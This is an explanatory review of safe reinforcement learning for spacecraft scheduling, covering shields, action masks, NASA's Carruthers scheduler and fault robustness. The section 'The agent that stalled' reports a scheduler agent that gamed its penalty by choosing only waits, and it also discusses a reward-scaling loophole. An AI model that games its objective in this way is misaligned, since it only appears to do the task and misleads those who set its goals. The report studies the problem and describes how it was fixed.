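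The type of shield may explain why Herrmann and Schaub didn't see the large drop that Reed and colleagues did. On this problem, Herrmann and Schaub's lookup table does nothing until the battery falls to 20% or the wheels reach 80% of their top speed. Reed and colleagues' shields enforce the same two limits, but they also block modes that might take the satellite past those limits, and the shields' model probably exaggerates that risk. An agent that trains with the lookup table therefore has more freedom to explore. However, Herrmann and Schaub did not test adding the shield to a finished PPO policy, the approach that worked best for Reed and colleagues.

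On Herrmann and Schaub's harder problem, which adds data storage and downlink, both versions of PPO settled on mediocre policies. A method that searches through possible sequences of actions and then trains a network on the results did better. Herrmann and Schaub suggest that the search benefited from being able to cross the shield's warning levels without breaking the real limits. This can't be the main explanation, because plain PPO could also cross them and still settled on a mediocre policy.

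Training with a shield saved computing time. When a satellite fails in training, the simulator has to generate a new set of targets while the other parallel simulations wait. Shielded satellites didn't fail, so shielded PPO took the least time of all the learning methods tested. However, an agent that never fails in training can't learn how much reward it would lose by failing.

### Ninety orbits with an unfamiliar shield

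Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's 2025 study followed Reed and colleagues' advice. They trained three policies without a shield on three-orbit episodes and tested them with and without one for 90 orbits, or about six days. At each decision the satellite could charge, downlink, desaturate or photograph one of the next 32 targets. The policies differed in how much they had to learn about safety:

- The nominal policy trained on the standard simulated satellite.
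- The cautious policy trained with a steady outside torque, which speeds up the wheels and drains more power.
- The greedy policy trained with such a large battery and such high wheel-speed limits that it never had to charge or desaturate.

They tested every policy with Reed and colleagues' three shields and with a handmade one that accounts for the next eclipse. The tests used 1,000 to 10,000 picture requests, spread evenly over the Earth or clustered around cities, with 50 runs for each combination.

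| Policy | Survived 90 orbits without a shield | Survived with a shield | Actions overridden by the three computed shields | Actions overridden by the handmade shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 49.8% | 99.67–100% | About 6% | About 1.6% |
| Cautious | 76.67% | 100% | Less than 3.7% | 0.75% |
| Greedy | 0% | 99.5–100% | About 38% | About 27% |

Training under harder conditions reduced the risk of failure from about 0.77% to 0.3% per orbit, assuming the risk stayed constant throughout the test. It also better prepared the policy for shields it had not trained with, which overrode it less often. Without a shield, this cautious policy also earned the most total reward.

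The handmade shield intervened far less than the computed ones and produced similar cumulative rewards. It had slightly more failures, but the difference was two or three runs in about 600, too few to rank the shields by safety.

### Less reward per orbit, more in total

In the city tests, a shield raised the nominal policy's total reward by helping the satellite survive, but lowered its reward per orbit. The shield sometimes makes the satellite charge or desaturate when it could be taking pictures. Survival matters even more for the greedy policy, which lasted only 2.38 orbits on average without a shield. It would have needed about 38 times as much reward per orbit to match the total of a satellite that survived all 90 orbits.

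The reward per orbit in this test also looks worse for satellites that survive, because each request gives a reward only once and the simulator doesn't add new ones. According to AVS Lab's tutorial, the number of available targets fell significantly during the original 90-orbit tests.

Suppose there are 1,000 requests worth an average of half a point each, or 500 points in total. A satellite that collects 20 points per orbit and fails after ten orbits averages 20 points per orbit. An equally good satellite that survives all 90 orbits and collects all 500 points averages only 5.6. Part of the apparent drop in points per orbit with the shield may therefore come from satellites surviving long enough to run out of targets. The tutorial's code fixes this by keeping a reserve of up to 15,000 targets and revealing new ones as the satellite takes pictures.

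### Why the greedy policy loses when targets are dense

A shield prevented failures almost as reliably for the greedy policy as for the other policies. With 1,000 or 2,000 requests and the handmade, one-step or two-step shield, the greedy policy received more reward than the two policies that had learned about safety, but both surpassed it as the number of requests rose further.

The greedy policy charges only when the shield forces it to. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub explain that this can happen while the satellite is passing over many targets. The other policies charge and desaturate at better times, much as Stephenson and colleagues' power-aware agents charged over oceans.

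When there are few requests, badly timed charging loses few pictures, because the satellite is rarely near a target when the shield takes over and may get another chance at a missed target in a later orbit. In that case, a policy that charges more than necessary gives up pictures for no benefit. When there are more requests than the satellite can photograph in 90 orbits, every minute of badly timed charging means fewer pictures.

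A shield can therefore keep a spacecraft alive even if its policy was trained without safety concerns, but it can't make the policy time its actions well. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's 2026 article also reports that policies trained with safety concerns did better than those trained without them in tests 30 times as long as the training episodes.

### If the shield stops working

Dependence on the shield matters partly because the shield could fail, perhaps through a software fault or a bad sensor reading. Without its shield, the greedy satellite would last less than four hours on average, so its operators might lose it before they noticed the problem. About half of the nominal satellites would still be working after six days without a shield. Satellites running either policy survive almost every test with a shield, so the difference would appear only in tests that turn it off.

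Action masking can create an even stronger dependence. When the mask allows only charging, the policy picks charging with 100% probability, whatever probability the network would otherwise have given it. Training can't increase that probability, so the network doesn't learn from the decision what to do without the mask. The agent can't incur an intervention penalty either, because it never picks a forbidden mode.

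This needn't be a problem if the mask runs every time the policy does. Zhang and colleagues trained the scheduler for NASA's Carruthers mission with its mask in place. For a satellite that makes its own decisions, engineers could train the policy with a shield and a small intervention penalty, then follow Hamilton and colleagues in testing the finished policy with and without the shield. Operators would learn from the unshielded test how long they would have to respond if the shield stopped working.

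## How did NASA's Carruthers mission enforce its limits?

Engineers have already used a masked policy on a NASA mission, the Carruthers Geocorona Observatory. The spacecraft photographs the ultraviolet glow of hydrogen in the exosphere, the outermost layer of Earth's atmosphere. According to NASA, it launched on 24 September 2025, reached its orbit on 8 January 2026 and began a two-year science mission on 1 March. It orbits L1, a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth towards the Sun.

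Zhang and colleagues built the scheduler at the University of Illinois and report that it has been the mission's default since launch. It runs on the ground and plans weeks or months of observations. Two teams check each schedule before upload.

### Pointing away from the Sun

At L1 the spacecraft never passes through Earth's shadow, so it doesn't have to save charge for eclipses, but its power depends on where it points. The solar panel is fixed to the body and faces away from the cameras. *The Carruthers Mission Concept and Performance* (Craig, Immel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel stays within 28 degrees of the Sun while the cameras watch Earth.

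The cameras' sensitivity may change in orbit, so the team sometimes turns them away from Earth to photograph stars of known brightness. This also turns the solar panel away from the Sun, which cuts power and heats the spacecraft. *Carruthers Data Processing Pipeline* (Zhang, Filippini and colleagues, 2026) gives the pointing limit as 42 degrees. A flat panel tilted that far catches about 74% as much sunlight as one facing the Sun, compared with 88% at 28 degrees.

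The mission sorts pointing angles into three "power regimes". In Regime 1 the spacecraft generates more power than it uses. In Regimes 2 and 3 it drains the battery.

| Where the spacecraft points | Limit |
|---|---|
| Regime 1 | No maximum, but at least 8 hours in a row within every 24 hours |
| Regime 2 | At most 8 hours per day |
| Regime 3 | At most 12 hours per four weeks |
| Any other angle | No imaging |

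The spacecraft also can't image in Regimes 2 and 3 for more than 8 hours without spending some time in Regime 1. It must stay in Regime 1 within 8 hours of a blackout window, a period that operators reserve for communications, manoeuvres or unloading the reaction wheels. An earlier paper by Zhang and Waldrop, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Rapid Spacecraft Science Operations Scheduling*, describes 6-hour communication windows about twice a week. Including the 8 hours on either side, two such windows rule out Regimes 2 and 3 for 44 of the week's 168 hours.

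The daily allowance resets at a fixed time, so it alone would permit eight hours in Regime 2 just before the reset and eight more just after. The recovery rule prevents this because it covers every 24-hour period, whenever it starts. The spacecraft must therefore begin a new eight-hour recovery within eight hours of the last one ending.

### Counting hours instead of charge

Before launch, engineers used models of the spacecraft to derive these rules. The scheduler only has to keep count of the hours. At each decision, the agent observes 359 numbers, including:

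- the time now, and the time left in Regimes 2 and 3;
- the time spent in Regime 1 over the past 24 hours, and the time since the last Regime 1 image;
- how often it has observed stars through each filter, and how long it has watched Earth;
- how many times it has scheduled each kind of observation.

The remaining hours work like the remaining allowance in Sauté RL.

The list includes neither battery charge nor temperature. A 40-minute observation uses exactly 40 minutes of its allowance, so the agent, unlike the Boulder agents, doesn't have to learn how fast each action drains the battery. The rules also cover heat, which most learning studies leave out, by limiting how long the spacecraft spends at angles that warm it.

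The agent doesn't manage the wheels or the data store. Craig and colleagues describe small weekly thruster firings that unload the wheels, and the scheduler plans around them. The spacecraft rules that Zhang and colleagues publish don't limit stored data. Omitting such a limit is probably safe, because Craig and colleagues list about 12 hours of downlink time a week and the mission needs only six or seven.

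### Packing images into activity blocks

If the agent chose every image separately, it would have to pick a target, a filter for each of the two cameras and an exposure time. Zhang and colleagues count 341 targets, 36 filter combinations and 60 exposure times, or about 737,000 choices per decision. A two-month schedule takes about 4,300 such decisions.

Grouping images into activity blocks reduced the problem. Each block is a ready-made sequence that the agent can only schedule whole. For each star, software works out how long each filter needs for a clear enough measurement, splits long exposures into images of under an hour and puts the filters in an efficient order. The block also includes 30 seconds for each filter change and ten minutes for turning to a new target.

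The agent then makes about 900 decisions, with 342 options for each. This cuts the number of possible schedules from about 10^25,000 to 10^2,280. It also lets operators check the camera rules once for each block instead of for thousands of images in every new schedule.

### The mask removes nine choices in ten

An activity block can't guarantee that the whole schedule obeys the power rules, because that also depends on what comes before and after the block. A mask enforces those rules by rechecking every block at each decision.

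Suppose the agent has 45 minutes left of its 12-hour allowance in Regime 3. The mask removes a star that needs 90 minutes in that regime but can leave one that needs 40. If a communication window starts in seven hours, the mask removes both stars, because only Regime 1 is allowed so close to a window.

Zhang and colleagues found that about 90% of blocks are infeasible at a typical step. A single rule can exclude many stars at once, such as every star in Regimes 2 and 3 when the spacecraft has to recharge. On average about 34 choices remain, and the agent spends its training comparing those instead of learning which of the 342 are feasible.

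The agent can always choose to do nothing for 30 seconds, which may leave a gap in the mask. The scheduler assumes that the spacecraft keeps pointing at its last target until the next observation starts, and counts that waiting time against the allowance. An agent that finished a Regime 2 observation with one minute of its allowance left could therefore exceed the limit by waiting two minutes. Zhang and colleagues say the mask makes power violations impossible but don't explain how it handles this case. The software may well handle it, and if it doesn't, the later checks should catch the violation.

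### Rewards for the required science

The mask stops the agent from scheduling a forbidden block, but it doesn't make the agent leave room for a required one. The scheduler uses rewards and penalties for that:

| Requirement | How the scheduler handles it |
|---|---|
| Image length, filter changes and turning time | Built into activity blocks |
| Power and heat | Mask |
| No imaging during blackout windows | Mask |
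| A set sequence of Earth images every day | Reward when scheduled, heavy penalty at the end if any are missing |
| Special calibration sequences, exactly once each | Mask prevents repeats; reward when scheduled, heavy penalty at the end if missing |
| Another calibration after every 21 to 24 hours of watching Earth | Heavy penalty at the end if the timing is wrong |
| Accurate measurement of camera sensitivity | Reward for improvement, checked every two simulated days |

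A penalty is enough to enforce the daily Earth sequence, because missing one doesn't endanger the spacecraft. For the power rules, a mask blocks any action that would break them, no matter how valuable a star is to the agent.

### The agent that stalled

For the last requirement, Zhang and colleagues first penalized the agent for the remaining error in its sensitivity measurements. The agent soon began choosing only the 30-second wait, which delayed the next penalty as long as possible.

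Discounting can make waiting worthwhile. Suppose training discounts rewards by 1% per decision and a penalty of 100 is due in two simulated days. An agent that schedules 15 blocks a day reaches the penalty after 30 decisions, when it counts for about 74. An agent that only waits reaches it after 5,760 decisions, when it counts for almost nothing. Unlike an agent that fails early to escape penalties, the waiting agent broke no rule, so the mask couldn't stop it.

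Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem by rewarding each improvement in accuracy and adding a small penalty for waiting. The average practice schedule then shortened from about 2,000 decisions to 1,700 as the agent learned to wait less.

Rewarding improvement also lets an agent gain by starting badly, because it then has more room to improve. If the error falls from 100 to 20, the agent earns 80 points, but if it falls from 40 to 20, it earns only 20. Zhang and Waldrop's earlier version penalized a large error at the first check to discourage this. The later version subtracts the error at the first check from the agent's score, so the total is −20 in both cases and a bad start brings no advantage.

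However, the later version also multiplies improvements by a factor that rises from 1 at the start of the schedule to 30 at the end:

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{29}{2}\left(1 - \cos(\pi\theta^2)\right)$$

Here θ is the fraction of the schedule already complete. Zhang and colleagues added the factor because later improvements tend to be small. Halfway through, α is about 5. If both agents made their improvement at that point, the one that started at 100 would score about 300 and the other about 60, so the loophole partly reopens. Any harm should be limited to the science, because the mask still applies and the team chooses its final schedule by the unscaled error.

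### How reliably does it produce a valid schedule?

Zhang and colleagues trained the policy with a version of PPO that accepts a mask. Training takes about five hours on one workstation and covers 10 million decisions, or roughly 5,000 to 6,000 complete schedules. It is this fast partly because the simulation counts hours instead of modelling the whole spacecraft. The policy then generates 50 schedules in about half an hour, and the team keeps the valid schedule with the lowest error.

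After the team tuned the training settings, 99% of schedules in experiments were valid without repair. The other 1% all missed some required science, but none broke a power rule.

The paper's 1% figure is hard to reconcile with its statement that an invalid schedule is "exceedingly rare" among the 50. If each schedule had an independent 1% chance of being invalid, about 40% of batches of 50 would contain at least one. The invalid schedules may instead have come mostly from a few poorly trained policies. In that case, a whole batch could fail, and generating more schedules from the same policy might not help. The team would then have to spend another five hours training.

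Ordinary PPO consistently failed to find a valid schedule with the same amount of training, because even a fairly good policy would break a rule in most practice schedules. By a rough calculation, an agent that picked a permitted block 99% of the time would get through 900 decisions without a mistake only about once in 8,500 attempts.

This is good evidence that the scheduler needed a way to rule out illegal blocks. It doesn't show that masking is better than a shield or a constrained formulation, because Zhang and colleagues tested neither. A shield that corrected forbidden choices would also have produced legal schedules, although it would have had to override an untrained agent about nine times in ten. A constrained policy that met the Regime 3 limit only on average could still have exceeded 12 hours in some periods. Zhang and colleagues also don't say how they penalized ordinary PPO for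 breaking rules, or whether ordinary PPO still used activity blocks, so the benefit of the mask can't be separated from that of the blocks.

### Comparison with simpler schedulers

Zhang and colleagues compared the agent with three simple methods that use the same activity blocks. Each method schedules the required observations first, then fills the gaps with observations of stars. One picks stars at random. The other two pick the star that should most reduce uncertainty about the camera's sensitivity, each using a different standard statistical measure (A-optimality or D-optimality).

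| Method | Error score, one month | Time on stars | Error score, two months | Time on stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random star | 289.56 | 52.0% | 270.48 | 36.9% |
| A-optimality | 268.03 | 51.1% | 260.41 | 35.7% |
| D-optimality | 283.31 | 52.9% | 252.64 | 37.2% |
| Learned policy | **256.98** | **43.8%** | **189.94** | **30.7%** |

The learned policy's error score was 4% lower than the best simple method's over one month and 25% lower over two. In the two-month schedule, it also spent three to four fewer days observing stars, leaving more time to observe Earth.

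Until the simple methods had placed the last required observation, they could fill gaps only with stars in Regime 1, while the agent could use any star the mask allowed. Some of the agent's advantage may therefore come from using hours in Regimes 2 and 3 that the other methods had to leave unused. A fairer comparison would be with a method that uses the same mask throughout and then tries to improve its schedule by swapping blocks. Zhang and colleagues argue that conventional optimization can't handle a problem this large, but report no test of it.

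The error scores come from a simulated camera, and it isn't clear how much a 25% reduction improves the mission's hydrogen maps. In a second paper under the *Carruthers Data Processing Pipeline* title, Zhang, Filippini and colleagues (2026) found that their calibration method works well with only 30 stars, though they assumed the spacecraft could observe any star at any time. The learned two-month schedule includes 202 stars, so the last few dozen may add little.

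### From the schedule to the spacecraft

The scheduler's speed makes it useful when plans change. In a rehearsal before launch, operators moved a long blackout window by three days, which invalidated the existing plan, and gave the science team 12 hours to produce a new one. The team changed only the blackout times in the mask, retrained the policy and had a valid schedule in about six hours. Zhang and Waldrop say that if the rules haven't changed much, the team can skip retraining and replan in 25 minutes.

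Fast retraining also means the policy doesn't have to cope with every possible change in the rules. When a limit changes, engineers edit the mask or a block and train a new policy. Power budgets, exposure times and pointing windows all changed in the weeks before delivery, and Zhang and colleagues report that updates took hours, where they used to take days of work.

Two more safeguards protect the spacecraft after a schedule is finished. First, the science team at Illinois and the operations team at the University of California, Berkeley, both check the schedule, and Berkeley converts it into timed commands. Second, if the spacecraft still exceeds a critical limit in flight, it stops following the plan. According to Craig and colleagues, it turns towards the Sun in a slow roll and then, if necessary, enters a safe mode that switches off the cameras.

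The checks by the two teams should catch a coding mistake in the mask, but they are less likely to catch a mistake in the power model, because the operations team also supplies the scheduler's limits. If the panel produced less power than the model predicts, eight hours in Regime 2 might drain the battery too far, and both the mask and a check against the same rule would allow it. Operators would have to notice the low charge in telemetry and tighten the rule, or rely on the onboard protection. The guarantee on spacecraft health, which Zhang and colleagues call "absolute", therefore covers only whether the schedule follows the rules.

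### The record in flight

Zhang and colleagues report that operations had relied on the scheduler for six continuous months when they wrote the paper. Most of that period came before the main science mission, when the plan called for observing more than 80 calibration stars. Since March the plan has been to turn to new stars only about once a week, which should make scheduling easier.

They describe the scheduler as, to their knowledge, the first deep reinforcement-learning system to serve as the default on a large NASA mission. NASA approved its use, but the evidence for how well it works comes from the people who built it, including Lara Waldrop, the mission's leader. NASA's announcements of the launch, the arrival at L1 and the start of science don't mention the scheduler. Craig and colleagues' August 2026 account of the mission describes planning with activity blocks and the checks at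 Berkeley but doesn't mention reinforcement learning.

None of these accounts reports how many schedules the spacecraft has flown, how many the operations team rejected, or how low the battery fell during long observations in Regimes 2 and 3. The number of rejections would show how often the mask missed a rule, and the battery readings would show whether the hour limits leave as much margin as the engineers expected.

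## Do the safeguards hold when the spacecraft differs from the simulator?

Engineers design a safeguard for a particular spacecraft, but that spacecraft changes after launch. Its battery holds less charge each year, its solar panels produce less power and its reaction wheels wear. Sometimes the simulator was already inaccurate before launch.

### What each safeguard assumes

In orbit, a policy trained with penalties or terminal failures keeps doing what worked in simulation. Suppose the satellite needs 30 watt-hours to get through an eclipse. With a 160 watt-hour battery, that is 19% of a full charge, and the policy might learn to enter eclipse with 25%. If the battery's capacity later falls to 100 watt-hours, 25% is only 25 watt-hours, and the battery runs out before the eclipse ends. The policy observes 25% in both cases, so it acts the same way.

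A constrained policy has the same weakness. If it met a 1% limit on failures in the simulator, it may not meet that limit on a satellite unlike the simulated ones. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses simulated diabetes patients, points out that a policy can satisfy its limits in training and still break them in use. The Lagrange multiplier is adjusted only during training, so it can't correct this after launch.

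A shield relies on thresholds or probabilities that engineers set before launch. Stephenson and colleagues' charging rule has a wide margin on a healthy satellite because it is designed for a drain of 100% of the battery per orbit, more than twice what the basic systems and camera use. If the battery shrank to 42% of its original capacity, the same power draw would drain all of it in one orbit, leaving no margin. Reed and colleagues' shields have a similar problem, because their probabilities come from simulations of a healthy satellite.

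### How much damage can a healthy satellite's policy tolerate?

Nagano and Schaub, in *Fault Resilience of Reinforcement-Based Satellite Autonomous Task Scheduling*, trained a policy on a healthy satellite and then tested it with faults. The satellite has four reaction wheels, one for each axis of rotation and a spare mounted at an angle to all three. A shield makes the satellite charge when its battery falls below 25% and desaturate its wheels when one passes 70% of its top speed. They tested each fault severity in 350 three-orbit runs, with the fault present from the start.

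| Fault | Levels tested | Little effect | Safety clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wheel out of control | Each wheel in turn | None | The two wheels that imaging and charging use most |
| Limit on one wheel's power | 0.001 to 10 W | Above 5 W | 0.01 W or less |
| Extra friction in one wheel | 10 to 1,000 times normal | Below 100 times | 400 times or more |
| Speed sensor off or stuck | One wheel | Reward nearly unchanged | Slightly more failures |
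| Smaller battery | 10% to 90% of normal | Above 90% | 40% or less |

A fault must be much more severe to reduce safety than to reduce reward. A satellite with a weak wheel turns slowly, so it misses its chance to photograph a target, but it usually still has time to turn its panels to the Sun.

At the safety thresholds for power and friction, the wheel has practically stopped working, even though the thresholds look generous. Normal friction in the simulated wheel is 0.0005 newton-metres. Friction 400 times higher equals the motor's full torque of 0.2 newton-metres, so the motor can't speed the wheel up at all. A power limit has a similar effect because power is torque times speed. At 400 revolutions per minute, 0.01 watts provides less than half the torque needed to overcome normal friction, while 5 watts provides 60% of full torque.

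The battery threshold probably depends on the shield. On the healthy satellite, 25% charge is 40 watt-hours, enough to run the basic systems for two hours. If the shield measures charge as a share of the shrunken battery, 25% of a battery at 40% capacity is only 16 watt-hours. The basic systems use about 12 of those in a 35-minute eclipse, which leaves about 4 watt-hours for the camera and the wheels. At that capacity, 98% of failures happened during eclipses.

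### When the wheel-speed reading is false

A faulty speed sensor gives wrong readings to both the policy and the shield. In these tests the wheels start at up to 60% of their top speed, and a stuck sensor keeps reporting the starting value. The shield acts only when a reading exceeds 70%, so a wheel with a stuck sensor can't trigger it, however fast it spins. A wheel whose sensor reads zero can't trigger it either.

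Still, few satellites failed. Nagano and Schaub explain that this is because the attitude control software commands torque and doesn't depend on the measured speed. They also found that false readings sometimes prevented desaturation when the satellite needed it.

The tests may have been too short to show the danger. BSK-RL's *Fault Environment Example*, the lab's sample code for such experiments, uses a Honeywell wheel that stores 50 newton-metre-seconds of angular momentum. If that figure applies at 6,000 revolutions per minute, the wheel holds 12.5 newton-metre-seconds at the experiment's limit of 1,500 revolutions per minute. The outside torque adds at most 0.57 newton-metre-seconds per orbit, so a wheel that starts at 60% of the limit would take almost nine orbits to reach it, three times as long as the test.

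False readings can also come from software. Whitney and Melville (2025), in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe a policy that ran aboard a small satellite called LIME but could not command it. After launch, they found that their software had put the wheel speeds in the wrong columns of the policy's input, and that some telemetry used different units from the simulator. A shield reading the same columns would have checked the wrong numbers. Whitney and Melville rewrote the software to find each value by name and began attaching units to the data, but had not yet uploaded the new version.

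LIME's hardware also differed from the simulator's. The simulated satellite unloaded its wheels with thrusters, whereas LIME has only magnetic torquers. Whitney and Melville tried to add torquers to the simulation but ran out of time.

### What training on faults recovered

In their second study, Nagano and Schaub started from a policy trained under harsher conditions. During training, the satellite's battery capacity shrank from 160 to 64 watt-hours and the outside torque rose to four times its normal strength, but no wheel failed. On a healthy satellite, this policy failed in none of 350 runs with a shield and in one without.

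A dead wheel still cost it roughly 70% or more of its reward, judging by the study's plots. The three remaining wheels are enough to point the satellite in any direction, but the attitude control software kept sending commands to the dead one. Most of the loss was therefore avoidable, and the study tried several ways of avoiding it:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| A dead wheel in half of the training runs | More satellites survived, but the policy earned less, especially on a healthy satellite |
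| The same, plus a network with memory | Learned slowly, with no effective charging until about 30 million decisions |
| The same without memory, but the agent observes that a wheel has failed | More reward and better survival |
| The agent also observes which wheel has failed | Similar survival and still more reward |
| No retraining, but the software stops using the dead wheel | Reward as good for two of the wheels and lower for the other two; survival worse for the two busiest wheels |

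Telling the agent about the fault helps because it can then behave differently on healthy and damaged satellites instead of finding one compromise for both. An agent that knows which wheel has failed also learns to spend less time on desaturation, since thrusters can't unload a wheel that doesn't respond.

Some plotted increases in reward exceed 1,000%, but the starting rewards are very low. For example, a satellite that has lost 95% of its reward and then gains 1,000% is back to only 55% of its healthy level. The study also assumes that the satellite identifies the failed wheel correctly and immediately.

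Partial faults are harder to prepare for because they vary in type and severity. Nagano and Schaub trained another policy on a random mixture of power, friction and sensor faults, and told it which wheel was faulty but not what the fault was. It usually earned more reward than the harshly trained policy when faults were mild, but more of its satellites failed when friction was at least 400 times normal.

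They attribute this to the harshly trained policy's greater caution, and also warn that a policy trained on many faults may adapt mainly to the common ones. Rarity doesn't easily explain the friction result, because if training drew friction evenly between 10 and 1,000 times normal, about 60% of the friction faults would have been at 400 times or more.

In the sensor tests, the policy trained on mixed faults failed in three of 1,050 runs. Nagano and Schaub call the difference in survival minimal, but at that rate about 8% of satellites would be lost over 90 orbits.

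### Training for an ageing satellite

Batteries and solar panels usually decline slowly. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub studied this kind of change by training 114 policies for a satellite that scans the ground, most of them with smaller batteries and many with stronger outside torque as well. They compared four training schedules:

- Constant: every episode is equally hard.
- Direct: training starts with a normal satellite and gets harder.
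- Inverse: training starts hard and gets easier.
- Domain randomization: the difficulty varies at random between episodes.

They then tested the policies without a shield on a satellite with half the battery capacity, solar panels 25% less efficient and three times the external torque. The longest test lasted 355 orbits.

| Training | Share of runs that failed |
|---|---|
| Normal satellite, three-orbit episodes | More than 40% |
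| Best three schedules with smaller batteries, three-orbit episodes | Less than 30% |
| Best schedule with smaller batteries and stronger torque, 14-orbit episodes | Less than 10% |

Longer episodes cut failures by more than half for some schedules. The best policy came from the direct schedule. Adding torque to the inverse schedule slightly increased failures, perhaps because an agent that finishes training on an easy satellite forgets some of what it learned on a hard one.

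This is good evidence that training can prepare a policy for ageing that designers expect. It is weaker evidence that a policy can handle unexpected changes, because the best policy had trained with even smaller batteries and stronger torque than the test used. Only the weaker solar panels were new to it. The remaining risk is also too high to fly a satellite without a shield. If 10% of satellites fail every 355 orbits, or 23 days, only about 19% will survive a year.

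### Why caution costs pictures

Harsher training makes an agent more cautious because the agent learns to associate a higher risk with the same battery reading. Suppose that taking a picture at 30% charge carries a 0.1% risk of failure with a healthy battery and a 5% risk with a worn one. The agent can't observe the battery's capacity, so if half its training episodes use a worn battery, it learns that the risk at 30% charge is about 2.55%. If it accepts a risk of at most 2.5% for a picture, it will refuse to take one at that charge on every satellite, including those with healthy batteries, where the risk is only 0.1%.

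Starting conditions can have the same effect. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub tried starting episodes with the battery anywhere from empty to full and the wheels at any speed up to their limit. Fewer satellites failed in the tests, but the policies trained on the harshest schedules earned less reward. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub think these agents failed too often in training and became overly conservative.

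Judging from Nagano and Schaub's plots, the policy trained on mixed faults earned roughly 20% to 60% more reward than the harshly trained one, even on a healthy satellite.

Harsher training doesn't always reduce reward. On the degraded satellite, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's best harshly trained policy scored 0.88 and lasted 351.7 orbits on average, compared with 0.75 and 312.9 orbits for the best policy trained on a normal satellite. Most of its advantage came from surviving longer, but it also earned about 4% more per orbit survived. They chose both policies based on their results in this test, so luck may account for part of the difference.

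*Improving Robustness of Autonomous Earth-Observing Spacecraft Using Training Environment Enhancements* reports a similar result for a group of satellites in different conditions, with 63% fewer failures and a 2.8% higher median reward. Moderately increasing the training difficulty can evidently reduce failures without lowering reward when some of the satellites are degraded.

Training with tighter resource limits can also fail to teach the agent much. Whitney and Melville gave their simulated satellite a smaller battery and lower wheel-speed limits because the policy had ignored both resources. After the change, the policy responded only slightly more to them and still chose to drift in almost every situation.

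Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub suggest giving the agent estimates of its battery's health and the external torque, so that it needs to be cautious only when the satellite is degraded. They haven't tested this, but Nagano and Schaub's results with known wheel faults make it look promising.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Designers have several other ways to protect a spacecraft that has changed. Satellite researchers have tested some of them together, but others remain proposals.

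| Remedy | Tests on a simulated satellite with ageing or faults |
|---|---|
| Wider margins | None in these studies |
| Harsher or randomized training | Without a shield for 355 orbits; with a fixed shield for three orbits |
| Training on specific wheel faults | With a fixed shield for three orbits |
| Recomputing the shield | None in these studies |
| Independent fault protection | Only switching off a dead wheel, together with harsher training and a fixed shield |

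Wider margins are the simplest remedy, because operators can change a threshold without any retraining. If the battery's capacity falls from 160 to 64 watt-hours, they would have to raise the charging threshold from 25% to 62.5% to keep 40 watt-hours in reserve, which would leave much less charge for taking pictures. Setting the threshold in watt-hours would make this adjustment automatic, if the satellite can estimate how much energy its battery holds. No battery threshold can compensate for a failed wheel, however.

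Recomputing a shield takes more work if its probabilities come from simulations. Reed and colleagues' shields needed 4 million runs, which would take about two days at the speed of Stephenson and colleagues' training. Engineers would also need to know what had gone wrong so they could first add the fault to the simulator.

Some shields update themselves instead. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) estimates how a system has changed and blocks actions according to how uncertain its predictions are. In simulated robot tasks outside the training range, it reduced violations while the agents performed about as well as before. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) uses a safety filter for robots that estimates and compensates for unknown loads. Both methods estimate the change from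 measurements, so a false sensor reading could make their estimates wrong too.

Retraining suits a lasting fault that engineers have already diagnosed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* prepares for such faults before launch, with one controller for a healthy satellite and nine for actuator failures. It also tests the controllers with hardware of the small satellite ArgoMoon in the loop. Using separate controllers requires a correct diagnosis in orbit and covers only faults anticipated in advance.

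A policy can be retrained on the ground to handle the actual fault, and Zhang and colleagues need less than six hours to retrain the Carruthers scheduler. Until the new policy arrives, the old one has to keep the spacecraft safe. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) proposes a way to adapt a policy to an unfamiliar system during use without breaking the system's limits. The method relies on earlier training with a range of related systems.

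Independent fault protection can catch problems that the policy and shield both miss, but only if it uses different evidence. A conventional check, which sends the satellite into safe mode when a measurement leaves its normal range, would miss a wheel-speed sensor stuck at 40%. Software could detect this fault by comparing the torque it commands with the reported change in speed, which would stay at zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends such monitoring, along with a cautious fallback policy, even for agents trained under constraints.

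None of these experiments shows how the remedies would work together as a satellite ages. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's 90-orbit shield tests included a policy trained under extra torque, but the satellite was in normal condition. Their 355-orbit tests used degraded satellites but no shield. Nagano and Schaub combined faults with a shield, but for only three orbits and with every fault present from the start. The lab's sample code lets designers choose when a fault begins, so they could test a satellite that develops a fault halfway through a long mission and has to wait for new thresholds or a new policy.
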